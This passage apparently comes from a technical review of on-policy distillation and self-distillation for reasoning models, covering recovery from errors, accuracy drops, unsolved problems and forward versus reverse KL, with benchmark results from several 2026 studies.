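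Researchers differ on how to use failed attempts. *DiffGate* (2026), which found almost identical disagreement on right and wrong mathematics attempts, applies the teacher's scores only to failures. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses all of a successful attempt but only an early part of a failed one. Restricting the scores to the early part fits the evidence from continuations better, because the teacher becomes less reliable as the student's text gets longer.

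### Students inherit poor recovery

A teacher that follows errors can also pass on this weakness through ordinary fine-tuning. To test recovery, Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted a model's solution to a problem it could solve, inserted the opening of a trace it had written for another problem, and let it continue. On mathematics problems that all 15 models in the study solved reliably, Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98% of the time. AM-Thinking-v1, which had the highest ordinary test scores of the 15, recovered only 33%.

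They then fine-tuned students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking-v1, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students scored about the same on MATH-500, but those trained on AM-Thinking-v1 traces became significantly worse at recovering. Every training trace had a correct answer, so filtering by answer could not have prevented this. AM-Thinking-v1 traces also produced the best student in Tian and colleagues' comparison of three teachers, which did not test recovery.

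The students of the other two teachers recovered better, so correct traces don't always teach poor recovery. The test also uses an irrelevant passage, which may be easier to notice than a plausible mistake. Reinforcement learning closed the gap, raising recovery by 15 to 29 points and MATH-500 accuracy by 5 to 8. Li and Goyal suggest this is because reinforcement learning exposes a student to its own failures and rewards it for recovering. On-policy distillation also exposes a student to its failures, but a teacher that recovers poorly may not be able to teach it much about recovering from them.

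### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the harm from solution-guided traces to a loss of expressed doubt, and they found the same problem when the student wrote the text. They trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on its own attempts, using scores from a copy of the model that had a full solution in its prompt. The student's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it slightly. The fall was smaller when the prompt contained only the solution's final write-up and not the reasoning behind it.

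This seems to conflict with the gains in programming and science. Kim, Luo and colleagues propose that confident, brief reasoning is enough when training and test problems are alike. The chemistry questions on which self-distillation had worked well came in only six main types, while their own mathematics set contained about 14,000 different problems. They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind reinforcement learning. It also lowered accuracy on competition problems outside the training set, most of all when there were few training problems. The results support the explanation, although programming and mathematics differ in other ways too.

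Testing a model in only one mode can hide part of the effect of training. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) trained a model by self-distillation with its long-reasoning mode turned off. In that mode, the model's average on five competition tests barely changed after 40 steps but fell from 8.7% to 5.8% after 100. With long reasoning turned on, the model from step 40 scored 40.4%, up from 36.3% before training.

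### Problems the student never nearly solves

If all of a student's attempts go wrong early, the teacher has little useful text to score. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how much this matters by distilling Qwen3-8B into students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Problems that a student had never solved in 32 or 48 attempts made up 23% to 60% of the tests but supplied at most an eighth of the gain. After training, a student was still less likely to solve a problem in one attempt than it had been to solve it at least once in all its attempts before training. That is a demanding comparison, but the share of problems solved at least once also barely grew in most cases. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, where that share rose from 40% to 70%.

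Like the small students trained on long traces, these students had trouble finishing long solutions. Within the first ten training steps, the share of attempts in which the smallest student finished its reasoning fell from 58% to 11%. In a typical unfinished attempt, the teacher's probability of stopping never rose above about one in ten million, so the student received almost no signal about where it should have stopped.

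In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student only on problems it solved at most three quarters of the time. All eight versions of the training lowered accuracy, even though the student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's. On easier problems, the same procedure raised a different student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2%. The decline is less certain than the eight results suggest, because five of the comparisons used the same student and the same 30 AIME problems. The untrained student's score varied from 40.0% to 46.7% across repeated tests, so a baseline that was high by chance would have made all five results look worse.

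A solution in the prompt does not always lead the self-teacher to the right answer either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues gave it full worked solutions to 57 problems that the student had never solved, and it reached the right answer only 17.5% of the time. On 13 problems that the student had solved occasionally, a solution raised accuracy from 25% to 75%.

The reverse KL can only reward tokens that the student has some chance of writing. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student learned to look up numbers in a memorised table and combine them, but it kept recalling wrong entries, such as 0135 instead of 8135. Training with the forward KL supplied the missing entries. The same limit can also protect a student from a teacher's mistakes. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher cut lists short in about 2% of its responses. Students trained with the forward KL learned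 this error, while those trained with the reverse KL made it in none of 6,400 samples.

Detailed feedback can help a student make progress before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues took nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, and trained the model on its own failed attempts at each one, using the error messages. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without training. The self-teacher could hardly ever solve these problems either, but it had some information about each failure from the error messages. Mathematics problems with only an answer key don't provide this kind of feedback.
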